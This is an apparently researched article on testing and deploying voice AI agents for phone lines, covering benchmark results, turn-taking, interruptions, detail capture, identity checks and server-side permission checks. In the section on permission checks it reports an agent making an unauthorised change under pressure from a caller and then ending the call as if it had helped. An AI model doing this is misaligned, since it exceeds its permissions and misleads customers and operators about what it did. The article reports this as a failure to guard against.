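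The researchers ran 144 scenarios five times each on five commercial models, and the walking scenarios another five times with clean audio, for 3,825 conversations in total. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed 49% of its tasks on average across the six settings. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 40%, the smaller GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini 19%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic about 1%.

In repeated runs, GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a 43% chance of completing a scenario on one attempt, but only a 21% chance of completing the same scenario on all three attempts. A customer could therefore make the same request on two calls and get the right result on only one of them.

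However, the model completed some scenarios nearly every time and others hardly ever. This is why the actual rate of three successes in a row is much higher than the 8% (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43) expected if every attempt had the same independent 43% chance. By running each type of call several times before launch, an operator can find the ones that the agent completes consistently and keep the others for people.

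The subject of the call also made a large difference. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20% of the banking calls and 67% of the travel calls, although the researchers built both sets from the same types of conversation. As in τ-voice, all the models misheard details. They misheard about one in six of the spoken credentials that callers used to identify themselves. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10%.

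Bhosale and colleagues also found that a correct final database does not always show that the agent succeeded. In some of their scenarios the agent should refuse or change nothing, so it could leave the records in the right state without understanding the request. They therefore check which actions the agent took and, where it matters, what it told the caller. GPT-Realtime-2.1 reached the right final state in 62% of conversations but passed the full check in only 43%.

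Every model except Nova 2 Sonic erred more often by doing too much than by doing too little. In the five business settings, the other four made more tool calls than necessary in at least half of their conversations. Some of the extra calls were probably harmless searches, but the excess was largest in travel, where doing nothing was most often correct.

EVA-Bench, another test from 2026, scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately on 213 business scenarios. One program plays the caller, and the software reruns any conversation in which that program made a mistake. Each scenario runs several times, so that a lucky success does not count as reliability. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of research on testing voice agents by Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), reports that no system scored above 0.5 out of 1 on both accuracy and experience.

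### The agents that people prefer

An operator who chooses a voice agent by listening to demonstrations may pick one that is pleasant to talk to but bad at the job. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lets operators compare the two qualities. People talk live with agents, without seeing their names, about everyday tasks such as booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway, and say which they prefer. The site converts these preferences into an Elo rating, as used in chess, and reports each agent's task success rate beside it.

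Of the 21 systems in one edition of the table, people liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best. In its fastest setting, it had a rating of 1046 and completed 75% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most tasks (95%) but ranked ninth in preference, with a rating of 908. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means people would choose Gemini over Grok about 69% of the time. An operator who made the same choice would get roughly five times as many failed tasks.

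Nova 2 Sonic came sixth in preference, with a success rate of 57%. The fifth-placed system, a cascade from the speech company ElevenLabs, had a success rate of 91%. By contrast, the cascade in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, which Lin and colleagues assembled from older OpenAI models, performed poorly. A cascade can be slow and inaccurate or among the most reliable systems available, depending on its parts and how well they are connected.

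In DuplexWorld, too, sound quality was a poor guide to task completion. Automatic ratings of sound quality were nearly equal for all five models, but GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed more than twice as many tasks as its smaller version. Nova 2 Sonic was better than any other model at ignoring coughs and background remarks, but it completed almost no tasks.

Several models took part in more than one of these tests, and their results differ enormously:

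| Model | τ-voice, realistic calls | Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | DuplexWorld | Artificial Analysis arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35% | 60% | – | 85% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% (April 2026) | – | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | – | 54% | 40% | 72–75% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | – | – | 1% | 57% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Booking a dental appointment takes a few details and one calendar change, while the DuplexWorld callers have problems that a company's website could not solve. A salesperson could truthfully quote either 81% or 49% for the same Grok model, but the arena figure is the better guide for a restaurant's booking line, and the DuplexWorld figure is better for a bank's complaints line.

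Results from live services are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answer to each call in advance. xAI reports that its agent resolves 70% of customer support inquiries for Starlink, a satellite internet service, without human help. The agent has 28 tools and can send replacement hardware or grant credits. The 70% figure comes from the seller, covers its showcase customer, and doesn't measure how many of the replacements and credits were correct.

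### How strong the evidence is

Few tests check what an agent actually did. Negi and colleagues examined 91 works that evaluate voice agents and found that only 13 check external records or a log of the agent's actions. The others score things like timing, sound quality or the wording of answers, often with another AI model as the judge. Of 21 tests of practical results, only five use real human speech.

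Few tests avoid both of these weaknesses. τ-voice and DuplexWorld check the records but use synthetic voices. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses real voices but only single recorded requests. Of the five tests with human speech, it is the only one that carries out the agent's tool calls, and it does so with mock functions. So these tests don't measure how often an agent makes the right change in a company's database for a real caller on a real phone line.

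The survey's counts are approximate. An AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, and one author then accepted each batch. The survey counted a check of the records as missing if a paper did not mention one, so the true number may be somewhat higher than 13. Negi and colleagues repeated the count for different groups of papers and found such checks uncommon in all of them.

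They propose a minimum standard for reports about voice agents, which they call TRG, for timing, recovery and grounded outcome. It sets no pass mark and produces no overall score. A report has to give:

- **Timing:** how long the agent took to respond, measured from which moment to which, and how long the slowest responses took. If the agent decides for itself when to speak, the report must also cover whether it chose suitable moments.
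- **Recovery:** what disturbed the conversation, and whether the agent afterwards got both the conversation and the task back on track.
- **Grounded outcome:** evidence from outside the agent that the right change took place, or that nothing changed when nothing should have.

When more than two people take part, the report must also show that the agent could tell who was speaking and acted only for those with permission. A phone agent may need this more often than it seems, for instance when a daughter helps her father through a call and both give instructions.

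Negi and colleagues applied the standard to a report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open speech-to-speech model that can use tools. The model scored 82.5% for choosing tools but got 33.0% of its tool calls exactly right. The 82.5% is an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the agent's calls that were needed, with recall (R), the share of the needed calls that it made: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If an agent calls three tools but the task needs only two of them, P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

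An F1 score for choosing tools doesn't measure whether the details inside each call are correct. An agent that picks the booking tool but enters the wrong day still gets full credit for its choice. A stricter score counts only cases in which every tool and every detail was correct, so it is far closer to what a caller cares about. In Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, GPT-Realtime scored 0.88 for choosing tools but completed 60% of the scenarios. An operator that sees a high score for "tool use" should find out whether it covers only the choice of tools or the details as well.

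The test behind the 33.0% figure compared the model's requests with the expected ones and did not check whether any database record changed. A correct request can still fail if the booking system rejects it or the connection drops.

The survey also assesses a report on a system that passes work to a background model, and one on Moshi, an early full-duplex model that has no tools. The first report came closest to meeting the standard. It gives a task completion rate of 57.3% on EVA-Bench, but the simulated caller in that test received the agent's words as text. Ten more reports, picked at random, all fell short, and none verified a result in external records.

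None of the three main reports measured whether the task was still correct after an interruption. The Moshi report did not test recovery. The other two recorded how the agent reacted when someone spoke over it, which is much easier to measure but does not show whether background work also stopped.

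## Handling pauses, interruptions and background speech

People in conversation usually reply within about 250 milliseconds. They predict the end of a sentence from its wording and intonation, so they have a reply ready when it comes. Cascades take one to two seconds to reply, according to *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue* (Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026). They usually wait for the caller to stop before starting work.

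An illustrative budget for one reply shows where the time goes:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting in silence to be sure the caller has finished | 500 ms |
| Recognising the caller's last words | 150 ms |
| Producing the first word of the reply | 400 ms |
| Turning it into sound | 150 ms |
| Sending audio over the network | 150 ms |
| Total | 1,350 ms |

This caller waits more than five times as long as in ordinary conversation, and the figure in the third row may be too low. LiveKit, one of the platforms that connect calls to models, measures the time to the first complete sentence because that is when the agent can start talking, which may be well after the first word arrives.

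The largest item is the half second of silence in which the software only waits to see whether the caller will continue speaking.

### How long to wait during a pause

Uberti and Malkani explain that the agent cuts callers off if its turn detector responds too early, and its replies feel slow if the detector responds too late. The simplest detectors end the caller's turn after a set length of silence. Lowering that threshold from 500 to 200 ms would reduce the total in the table to 1,050 ms, but the agent would treat any pause longer than 200 ms as the end of the turn. Raising it to a full second would protect hesitant callers, but everyone would wait 1,850 ms for a reply, even after a plain "yes".

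Callers often pause for half a second or more when they read a number off a card, spell a name or search for a word in a second language. In one τ-voice call, the simulated caller had spelled her first name and given one letter of her surname when the agent interrupted with "M E I, got it". She stopped, the agent asked for the rest of the surname, and she had to continue from where she had stopped. This delayed the call by only a few seconds, but a caller who stammers could be interrupted like this on every question.

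Operators can adjust many detectors. OpenAI's *Guide* to building voice agents with its Agents SDK, a software kit, lists settings for how readily the detector reacts to sound and how much silence it requires. The right amount of silence varies within a call. A short wait is enough after "Is that correct?", but a caller who has to find a booking number needs longer, so operators may want to change the setting during the call if they can.

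A detector can also use the caller's words. "I'd like to move it to" is plainly unfinished, however long the pause after it. But Negi and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding text to the detector's other signals could make it end turns too early more often. They also warn that a report giving only a detector's fastest setting omits the drawbacks of that speed. An operator comparing products therefore needs to know how often each one cut callers off at its advertised response time.

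A full-duplex model such as GPT-Live changes the trade-off because it can start replying without waiting for a detector, then stop if it started too early. It still has to determine whether a pause is the end of a thought, and Uberti and Malkani give no figures for how often it gets this wrong.

The operator also loses a numeric threshold that it could adjust. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove the commands that start a turn and to describe the behaviour they want in the model's instructions, under headings such as "Backchannel policy" and "Interruption policy". An operator can predict the effect of a 700 ms threshold fairly well, but it has to test the agent with slow speakers to find out what an instruction like "give callers time to finish" does.

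### Preparing a reply before the caller finishes

A cascade can save time by predicting the end of a sentence, as people do. Udupa and colleagues trained a small model to estimate from sound alone whether a speaker will finish within a set period, called the horizon. They added it to Unmute, an open-source cascade, with a horizon of 960 ms.

When the model predicts the end of the speaker's turn, the system copies the conversation so far. The language model writes about ten tokens of a reply from the unfinished transcript, and the speech synthesiser turns them into audio, which the system holds back. If the ordinary turn detector then confirms that the speaker has finished, the system plays the prepared audio at once and the language model continues the sentence using the full transcript. If the speaker keeps talking, the system replaces the unused audio the next time it predicts the end of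 the turn.

The average delay fell from 1,195 to 690 ms, but the system throws away some of its work as a result. Udupa and colleagues measure this waste by dividing the number of premature starts in a turn by the largest number possible, which is roughly (T − h) / h, rounded up, for a turn of length T and a horizon h. A five-second turn with a 960 ms horizon has room for five premature starts, so one premature start scores 20%. The average in the Unmute test was 28.4%. This is a share of the possible waste, although the paper's abstract describes it as a 28.4% increase in speculative computation, so an operator's computing bill won't necessarily rise by that much.

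In the illustrative budget, a correct prediction would cut 700 ms from the caller's wait, the time taken by recognition, the language model and synthesis. The caller would still wait 650 ms for the silence and the network. The method therefore makes replies faster, but the turn detector waits no longer before ending the caller's turn, so a hesitant caller is as likely to be cut off as before.

Longer warnings bring more false starts. In tests on recorded speech, one setting gave a median warning of 640 ms, but the system started too early at least once in 66% of turns. With a more cautious setting, the figures were 480 ms and 34%. The predictions were better for task-oriented conversations than for casual ones, which is encouraging for a booking line.

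The speaker never hears a false start, but a reply prepared early can still go wrong. If someone says "Thursday, or no, make it Friday", the system may have to continue from an opening it already prepared about Thursday. Operators should also let the system guess ahead only to prepare speech or run harmless searches, because a booking made on a wrong guess can't simply be discarded like unused audio.

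### What should happen when a caller interrupts

While the agent is talking, the software has to decide when the agent should stop. It first has to detect the caller's voice, which is harder on a speakerphone because the agent's own speech can come back down the line. Then it has to work out whether the caller means to interrupt. If the caller says "No, the other card", the agent should stop and listen, because that is a correction. It should keep talking if the caller says "Mm-hmm", which is a backchannel, or "Put your shoes on", which is probably meant for a child nearby.

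When a caller talks over the agent, the words alone often don't show whether the agent should stop. "Yeah" is an answer if the agent has just asked "Shall I cancel it?", but halfway through an explanation it may only show that the caller is listening. Negi and colleagues describe a test called ECHO that keeps the overlapping words the same and changes what came before them. An agent passes only if it stops in one case and keeps talking in the other, so an agent that always stops will fail.

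If the caller does want to interrupt, the agent's voice has to stop at once. The software must stop both the model and the audio playback, because a model can generate speech faster than it plays. According to OpenAI, the server may have finished generating a reply while the player still has a second of audio waiting. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop playback immediately and clear the queue. If the software stops only the model, the agent keeps talking over the caller until the queue runs out.

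Next, the software has to remove whatever the caller didn't hear from the conversation history. Otherwise, if the caller heard only one and a half of four sentences, the model will carry on as if they had heard all four.

The agent can then return to the task, which may have changed. If the caller said "Actually, Friday instead", OpenAI advises that the operator's software record Friday as the current request and clear any confirmation for Thursday. Silencing the agent does not stop its background work, so the software should also give the task a new version number, which lets it recognise and discard a late result for Thursday.

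### A fee that the caller never heard

Suppose a hotel's agent produces this reply: "I can cancel that room for you. The refund will reach your card within five days. There is a cancellation fee of forty pounds. Shall I go ahead?" The reply takes nine seconds to play, but the model finishes producing it after three. Four seconds into playback, the caller has heard about the refund but not the fee, and interrupts with "Yes, please do that".

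The software stops the audio but doesn't change the conversation history, which still shows that the agent stated the fee and asked for permission, and that the caller said yes. The model cancels the room and the hotel charges forty pounds. If the caller complains, the hotel may check a transcript made from the same text and find what looks like clear consent.

To prevent this, the software has to work out what the caller heard. Phone audio in the G.711 format takes 8,000 bytes a second, so the full reply is 72,000 bytes long, and 32,000 bytes, or four ninths, had played. The simplest estimate assumes that the words are spread evenly over the audio, as the τ-voice software does when it matches text to sound. Four ninths of the reply's 144 characters is 64, so the estimate ends at "The refund will reach your card", well before the mention of the fee.

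Speech varies in pace, and audio takes time to travel from the player to the caller's ear. The software should therefore count a sentence as heard only if it finished playing some time before the interruption. The fee ends at character 126, or about 7.9 seconds, so the agent should still repeat it if interrupted at eight seconds. VoiceLight, a research system that Negi and colleagues describe, similarly treats only audio that played as the authoritative history.

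An operator can't always use this method. GPT-Live's transcript timestamps are too imprecise for it, so the operator has to track playback in its own audio player, and with direct SIP the audio doesn't pass through such a player. On those calls, the operator can still instruct the model to state the fee again, and its server can refuse to cancel the room until it has a valid confirmation.

It also helps if the agent asks "Shall I cancel the room and charge you forty pounds?" as a separate question. An interruption then cuts off much less, and a "yes" after the question has one clear meaning. The hotel can require that exchange before it takes any money.

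### How often agents stop for the wrong sounds

The τ-voice test measured these decisions as well as task completion. In the simulation that Ray and colleagues built, a language model considers every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or make a listening sound. These are the results for the realistic calls:

| Realistic calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied when the caller finished | 81% | 100% | 91% |
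| Stopped within two seconds of an interruption | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Kept talking after "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and sneezes | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Ignored speech to someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |
| Interruptions by the agent per 100 caller turns | 21 | 14 | 84 |

OpenAI's model answered every turn and stopped talking for every interruption, but it also reacted to nearly every sound it should have ignored. Its selectivity, the average of the three rows about such sounds, was 6%, compared with 54% for Google's model and 57% for xAI's. A polite "mm-hmm" from the caller would stop this agent almost every time.

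xAI's model had the opposite problem. It talked through listening sounds as it should, but it also talked over the caller nearly once per turn. Even on clean calls, where the caller never interrupted, it did so 44 times per 100 turns. Google's model interrupted less but failed to reply to about a fifth of the caller's turns.

The paper is inconsistent about which agent interrupts least. In one sentence it is Google's model, at 21%, but in the tables it is OpenAI's, at 14%. OpenAI's model also has the lowest rate in each of the three businesses. The tables are more likely to be right.

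The test counts every interruption by the agent as an error, although some would be welcome. For example, the agent should interrupt if a caller giving a long account of a billing problem mentions that the kitchen is on fire. Negi and colleagues point to another test, FLEXI, which checks whether an agent intervenes in an emergency.

The percentages describe older models and are probably out of date, but the trade-off between false stops and missed interruptions is likely to last longer. If an agent waits to be sure that a caller is interrupting, it will sometimes talk over someone who urgently wants to correct it. Reacting to every sound mostly avoids this but causes false stops. On a line that reads out terms or takes payments, a false stop usually does less harm than a missed correction, provided that the agent can then resume where it stopped.

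### Finding the way back to the task

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents say after a customer interrupts them. The researchers, from the voice AI company Boson AI, wrote 45 synthetic conversations in which an agent guides a customer through a fixed procedure, such as an application for disaster housing. The conversations contain 428 interruptions. At each one, a model receives the conversation up to that point and produces the next reply. The test therefore assumes that the software has already stopped the agent's audio and corrected the conversation history.

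Another AI model scores each reply in two ways. For task fulfilment, it compares the reply with one from an older model, GPT-4o Audio, and picks the one that does more to advance the procedure. For recovery quality, it applies two to four requirements written for that interruption, and the reply has to meet all of them. These are the recovery scores for three of the 27 configurations:

| What the caller does | What the agent should do | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
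|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail or asks a question | Deal with it, then return to the task | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Tries to hurry the agent | Skip ahead | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Corrects something said earlier | Use the new information and continue | 73% | 63% | 57% |
| Changes the subject | Deal with it, then return to the task | 76% | 78% | 74% |
| Says "mm-hm" | Continue from the same word | 19% | 68% | 24% |
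| Objects | Respond calmly and offer an alternative | 72% | 75% | 66% |

A caller's "mm-hm" caused the most trouble, although it should have been the easiest interruption to handle. OpenAI's models continued correctly after it only 7% to 31% of the time. Otherwise, they restarted the sentence, thanked the caller for following along or moved to another step. In one example, the "mm-hm" came just after the agent said the first word of "Back to your registration". The correct reply continued with "to your registration", but the incorrect one began with "Before we continue" and jumped to a different stage. Google's Gemini 2.5 models continued correctly 62% to 68% of the time, but its newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13% to 32% of the time.

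An agent avoids this problem if it keeps talking through an "mm-hm", but in τ-voice, OpenAI's model stopped for 98% of them. The two tests used different versions, so their figures can't be multiplied together. Even so, they suggest that a polite listener could repeatedly disrupt an agent. An operator can check this before launch by saying "mm-hm" during each of the agent's important sentences.

GPT Realtime 2 was the best at advancing the task, winning 73% of its comparisons with GPT-4o Audio, but it met all the recovery requirements only 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recovery score, 70%, but won 59% of its comparisons. An agent can therefore advance a procedure while repeating itself or ignoring part of what the caller said.

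Mishearing explains little of this for the Gemini models. The scores of six Gemini configurations hardly changed when Tang and colleagues gave them a transcript instead of the caller's audio. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored about eight percentage points higher on task fulfilment and six higher on recovery when given text. Their performance also declined about 3.3 times as fast as that of the commercial models as conversations grew longer.

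The scoring model agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. This is a reasonable check on the model, but it also suggests that people differ about what counts as a good recovery. The corrections row is the least certain because the test contains only 25 corrections.

*EchoChain* concentrates on interruptions that bring new information. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, who work at the data company Labelbox, played cloned voices to four models and cut in at a fixed delay after each model began to speak. Human reviewers then checked whether the rest of the answer took the new information into account. They found three main kinds of failure:

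- **Contextual inertia:** the agent acknowledges the new information but doesn't use it. A caller says that she avoids caffeine, and the agent still recommends a drink that contains it.
- **Interruption amnesia:** the agent forgets something it had been doing correctly. In one conversation, it gave times in two time zones as requested, then dropped one of them after another interruption.
- **Objective displacement:** the agent deals with the interruption and abandons the original request. Asked to compare some regulations and then to flag one more point, it gives the extra point without the comparison.

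Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5% of the 200 conversations, GPT-Realtime 45%, Nova 2 Sonic 26.5% and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash 16.5%. The models would probably do better on ordinary calls. The software sent a conversation to the reviewers only after detecting a likely failure by one of the models, so the collection leaves out conversations that the first model handled well.

To test how much the interruptions mattered, Modi and colleagues reran 48 of the conversations but waited until the models had finished speaking before giving them the same new information. Failures fell from 92 to 55. They conclude that interruptions cause a large share of the errors, which is plausible, although some of the fall may come from rerunning conversations chosen partly because a model had failed. Many of the requests were also hard without any interruption, since 55 failures remained.

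Neither test lets the agent change a record. An agent that says "Friday, then" can therefore pass a test of speech even if its booking request would still have contained Thursday. Of the 35 works on recovery that Negi and colleagues examined, nine check records or a log of actions at some point in the evaluation, though not necessarily after the interruption. Operators therefore have to interrupt test calls at awkward moments themselves and then check the booking system.

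### Several people on one call

Most of these tests treat a second voice as noise to ignore. But when a couple phones a travel company on speaker, each person may have their own request. The agent receives all the voices mixed together in one audio stream.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, tested 13 voice agents in this situation. In one example, a family is travelling to the airport and a parent needs to arrive by ten. A child interrupts to ask for a detour to a park while others chatter. The agent has to notice who wants what, check whether the detour leaves enough time and get the parent's approval.

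Separate programs play the participants, each with its own goals, knowledge and permissions, and they react to what the agent says. The test has 100 scenarios, each in eight versions that vary in group size, naturalness of speech and amount of follow-up. The agent succeeds only if it handles every participant's request properly, respects everyone's privacy and leaves the records in the right state. If it reveals one person's medical details, it fails even if it books another person's flight correctly.

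The best commercial system succeeded in 62% of the cases that needed only conversation. The highest score with tools was 65%, on a different set of scenarios. No open-weight model reached 20%. These results were published in November 2026, and the commercial systems included Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0, so they cover much newer models than the τ-voice scores do.

Groups of four to seven people were harder for all the capable systems than groups of two or three. Few phone calls involve seven speakers, so the results for smaller groups are more useful to an operator. The scenarios are also set in shared spaces such as cars and homes, where the microphone may pick up people more clearly than a phone across the room would.

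Separating the voices solves only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues removed the overlaps so that people spoke one at a time, and supplied cues about who was speaking and what each person meant. With this help, the best open-weight model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, succeeded in 31% of sessions, up from 19%. The open-weight models mostly respected privacy and permissions, but over several turns they lost track of who had asked for what and which requests were still open.

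An operator whose agent serves one account holder at a time can avoid much of this difficulty. When a second person joins in, the agent can ask who is speaking, finish one request before starting the next, and repeat the final decision to the account holder. If the voices keep overlapping, it can ask one person to speak for both or transfer the call to a staff member.

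## Controlling what the agent does during a call

A customer phones an online shop and says, "I've moved. Can you send my order to 15 Fallow Road instead?" The agent can agree in one sentence, but the parcel will go to the right house only if a series of steps succeeds, most of which the caller can't hear.

| Step | What can go wrong | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent changes the address for all future orders, not just this one | The next order goes to the wrong place |
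| Capture of details | The agent hears "50" instead of "15" | Often only when the parcel doesn't arrive |
| Identity check | A stranger passes, or the real customer fails | The customer complains, but a stranger's call looks normal |
| Read-back | The agent pronounces the address unclearly, or the caller isn't listening | The caller says "yes" to the wrong address |
| Confirmation | The agent treats "mm-hmm" as consent | The customer disputes the change later |
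| Permission check | The shop relies on the model to apply its rules | The records contain a change that the rules forbid |
| Execution | The agent sends no request, or sends two | The server's log shows none, or two |
| Verification | The software treats "request received" as "address changed" | The order still has the old address |
| Spoken result | The agent announces success too early, or the caller talks over it | The caller hangs up misinformed, or rings again |

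Few of these failures produce an error message. A misheard order number usually produces one, because the shop has no such order, but a misheard house number doesn't if the house exists.

### How small errors add up

The agent may need five details for this change: the order number, surname, house number, street and postcode. If it captures each one correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in about 86% of calls (0.97⁵). To get all five right in 99% of calls, it would need to capture each one correctly 99.8% of the time.

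The agents researchers have tested are far from that. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) gave agents 200 short calls in which they had to obtain a single value, such as a name or a date, and store it exactly. The simulated caller was very cooperative, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any mistake the agent read back. Each call ran under three conditions: an ordinary line, a noisy line, and a caller who interrupted and restarted sentences.

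A text agent completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents stored the right value under all three conditions in only 14% to 41% of tasks, though the models they used, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, now have newer versions. Across the voice agents, the success rate was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 30% for personal names, 10% for street addresses and 2% for medicine names. Unlike a phone number, which has a fixed format, a street can have almost any name.

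The agents were also poor at choosing when to check. OpenAI's and Google's models checked about two thirds of the values they had misheard, but also half of those they had heard correctly. The agents corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. Sometimes they kept the wrong value or made up a new one. Each agent understood some synthetic voices 15 to 28 percentage points better than others, but none checked more often with the voice it understood worst.

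The agents did better when instructed to ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct it and get confirmation before saving it. Success under all three conditions rose to 37–54%. A fixed procedure also helps when the agent mishears a caller but shows no sign of doubt.

In calls that required three details, the agents captured each one correctly 75% of the time and all three in 53% of calls. If errors had been independent, the agents would have captured all three in only 42% of calls. The mistakes were therefore somewhat concentrated in certain calls, and multiplying the accuracy rates for each detail slightly overstates the number of calls with an error. When the software checked each value and let the agent retry before moving on, success on calls with several details rose from 64% to 82%.

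One misheard value can also use up the rest of the call. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model on the same customer service tasks by speech and by text. The model misheard a value in 32% of the spoken runs and made the equivalent error in 2% of the text runs. A wrong value made a lookup fail, and the agent often repeated the same lookup until it ran out of steps. OpenAI advises against repeating a failed request with the same details. The agent should instead read back the value it used and ask whether any part is wrong.

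Fan and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding successful tool calls and completed tasks. On τ-voice, its recovery rate after mishearing something rose from 42% to 62%. The trained model asked callers to spell names and tried another way of finding the record when the first failed, although the researchers had not specifically rewarded either behavior.

### Four ways to confirm a detail

These are rough estimates of the time needed to confirm one detail of about ten characters, including the agent's question.

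| Method | Time | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the value back | 5–10 seconds | Dates, phone numbers, order numbers | The caller may agree without listening |
| The caller spells it | 10–15 seconds | Surnames, streets, email addresses | Some letters still sound alike |
| The caller uses the keypad | 10–15 seconds | Numbers | Entering letters is awkward |
| The caller checks or corrects a text message | 30–60 seconds or more | Full addresses, email addresses | The caller needs a mobile phone and a signal |

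In the experiment by Ray and Barres, the prescribed procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to a call that collected one value, so using it for five details could add about two minutes. The shop can save much of that time by asking for fewer details. Once it has found the order, it may need only the new postcode and house number, because it can look up the street. The lookup also catches some errors. If the postcode has no number 50, for example, the agent can ask again.

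OpenAI recommends collecting one value at a time and reading numbers digit by digit. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easier to confuse than "one, five" and "five, zero." If the caller corrects a digit, the agent should repeat the whole number, in case it changed the wrong digit.

A read-back works only if the agent pronounces the value correctly. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that mispronounced names and codes were by far the most common fault in the agents' speech. Mispronunciations by the agent did not affect the τ-Elicitation scores, so real read-backs may catch fewer errors than those results suggest. xAI's *Speech to Speech* describes a setting that replaces a word with a phonetic spelling before the agent says it. The transcript keeps the normal spelling, so a reviewer has to listen to the recording to know what the caller heard.

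When spelling and read-back have both failed, a third attempt by voice is unlikely to help much. Of the values that agents in τ-Elicitation first got wrong, 35% ended up correct when the agent used both methods, compared with about 25% when it used one. The agents chose when to use each method, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the calls were. Keypad entry avoids speech recognition. For typed text, such as a reply to a message, OpenAI recommends passing the exact characters to the background model.

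### Who is calling, and what they may change

Someone who knows the order number could be the customer, a flatmate or a thief who has seen the confirmation email. The phone number doesn't prove who is calling. Correct answers to personal questions are also weak evidence, as the misdirected Social Security payments showed.

A familiar voice is also poor evidence of who is calling. xAI lets its customers clone a voice from a short recording, and criminals can use similar software. Voice matching may help flag a suspicious call, but a match shouldn't be enough to authorize redirecting a parcel or a payment.

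A better identity check uses something outside the call, such as a code sent to a phone number that was on the account before the call began. The message should say what the code will do, for example "Use this code to change your delivery address", because fraudsters persuade people to read codes out. Until the caller passes the check, the agent should repeat only what the caller has said, because a question like "Are you still at 8 Mill Lane?" would tell an impostor where the customer lives.

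Stricter checks also turn away more genuine customers. In *EVA-Bench*, authentication success rates on clean audio ranged from 60% to 93% across 12 systems. Some of the failures were calls that broke off early. In one cascade, authentication succeeded in 65% of all calls but 86% of those that finished properly. The shop therefore needs another route for callers who fail the check, such as its website or a member of staff.

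Negi and colleagues point out that an identified speaker may still have no right to give a command or hear a private answer. For example, a husband can prove who he is and still have no right to redirect his wife's order. So the shop's records have to state who may act on each account, and for which purposes.

Even a caller who is who they claim to be may be acting under pressure. US guidance on elder fraud treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) presents a test of whether agents act on such sounds. Each of its 183 scenarios, from 14 sectors, keeps the caller's words the same and changes only the audio, in a way that changes the correct tool call. A cascade that passes only a transcript to its language model cannot tell the versions apart.

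### Permission checks in ordinary code

A caller can also pressure the agent. Fan and colleagues saw an agent make an unauthorised change for an insistent caller, then end the conversation as if it had helped. They suggest an emotional tone has more effect in audio than in a transcript, but they did not measure how often such changes happened in text. Their training reduced wrong changes on τ-voice from 23% to 10% of tasks, which is still far too many for a shop to accept.

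The shop can prevent many of these changes by putting its rules in the program that carries out the request. That program receives an order number and an address, so the caller's tone has no effect on it. Before changing anything, it should check that:

- the caller has passed the identity check and may change this order;
- the order has not left the warehouse;
- the new address exists and the shop delivers there;
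- the address matches the one the caller confirmed, and nobody has changed it since.

For the last check, the server has to save the exact address that the agent read back. The check still depends on a model or a transcript to determine whether the caller said "yes", and either can be wrong. For an expensive or irreversible action, the agent can ask the caller to press 1, which gives the server a signal that doesn't depend on speech recognition.

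OpenAI suggests that the agent should do simple lookups without asking for confirmation, but confirm an exact identifier before using it to find a record. The agent should ask before changing an account, and state the amount, the target and the consequence before taking a payment or cancelling something. An agent told to confirm everything would ask permission even to check an order's status, and callers who are asked too often may start saying "yes" automatically.

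The operator can also limit the damage by giving the agent narrow tools. A tool that changes the delivery address of one order is safer than one that can edit the whole customer record. Operators need to take particular care when the tools are on a remote server that the provider connects to. In xAI's service, the agent can use every tool on such a server unless the operator lists the ones it may use. Tool limits apply whatever the agent says, so they still work if a check on its speech misses something.

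### Work that continues after the agent stops talking

Suppose the caller has confirmed Fallow Road as the delivery address and the agent has sent the request. She then says, "Wait, send it to my office." The agent stops talking, but the first request is still on its way to the warehouse. If it arrives after the request with the office address, the warehouse may overwrite the office address with Fallow Road. The agent could tell her that the parcel is going to her office just before the overwrite makes that false.

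Providers handle such interruptions differently. With GPT-Live, the operator's software has to cancel the background work, and OpenAI tells operators to confirm that the cancellation succeeded before announcing it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* states that an interruption makes the server discard pending tool calls and send the operator a list of them. The operator may then try to undo any effects. Discarding a call stops the model from waiting for its result, but it can't recall a request that the shop's software has already sent to the warehouse.

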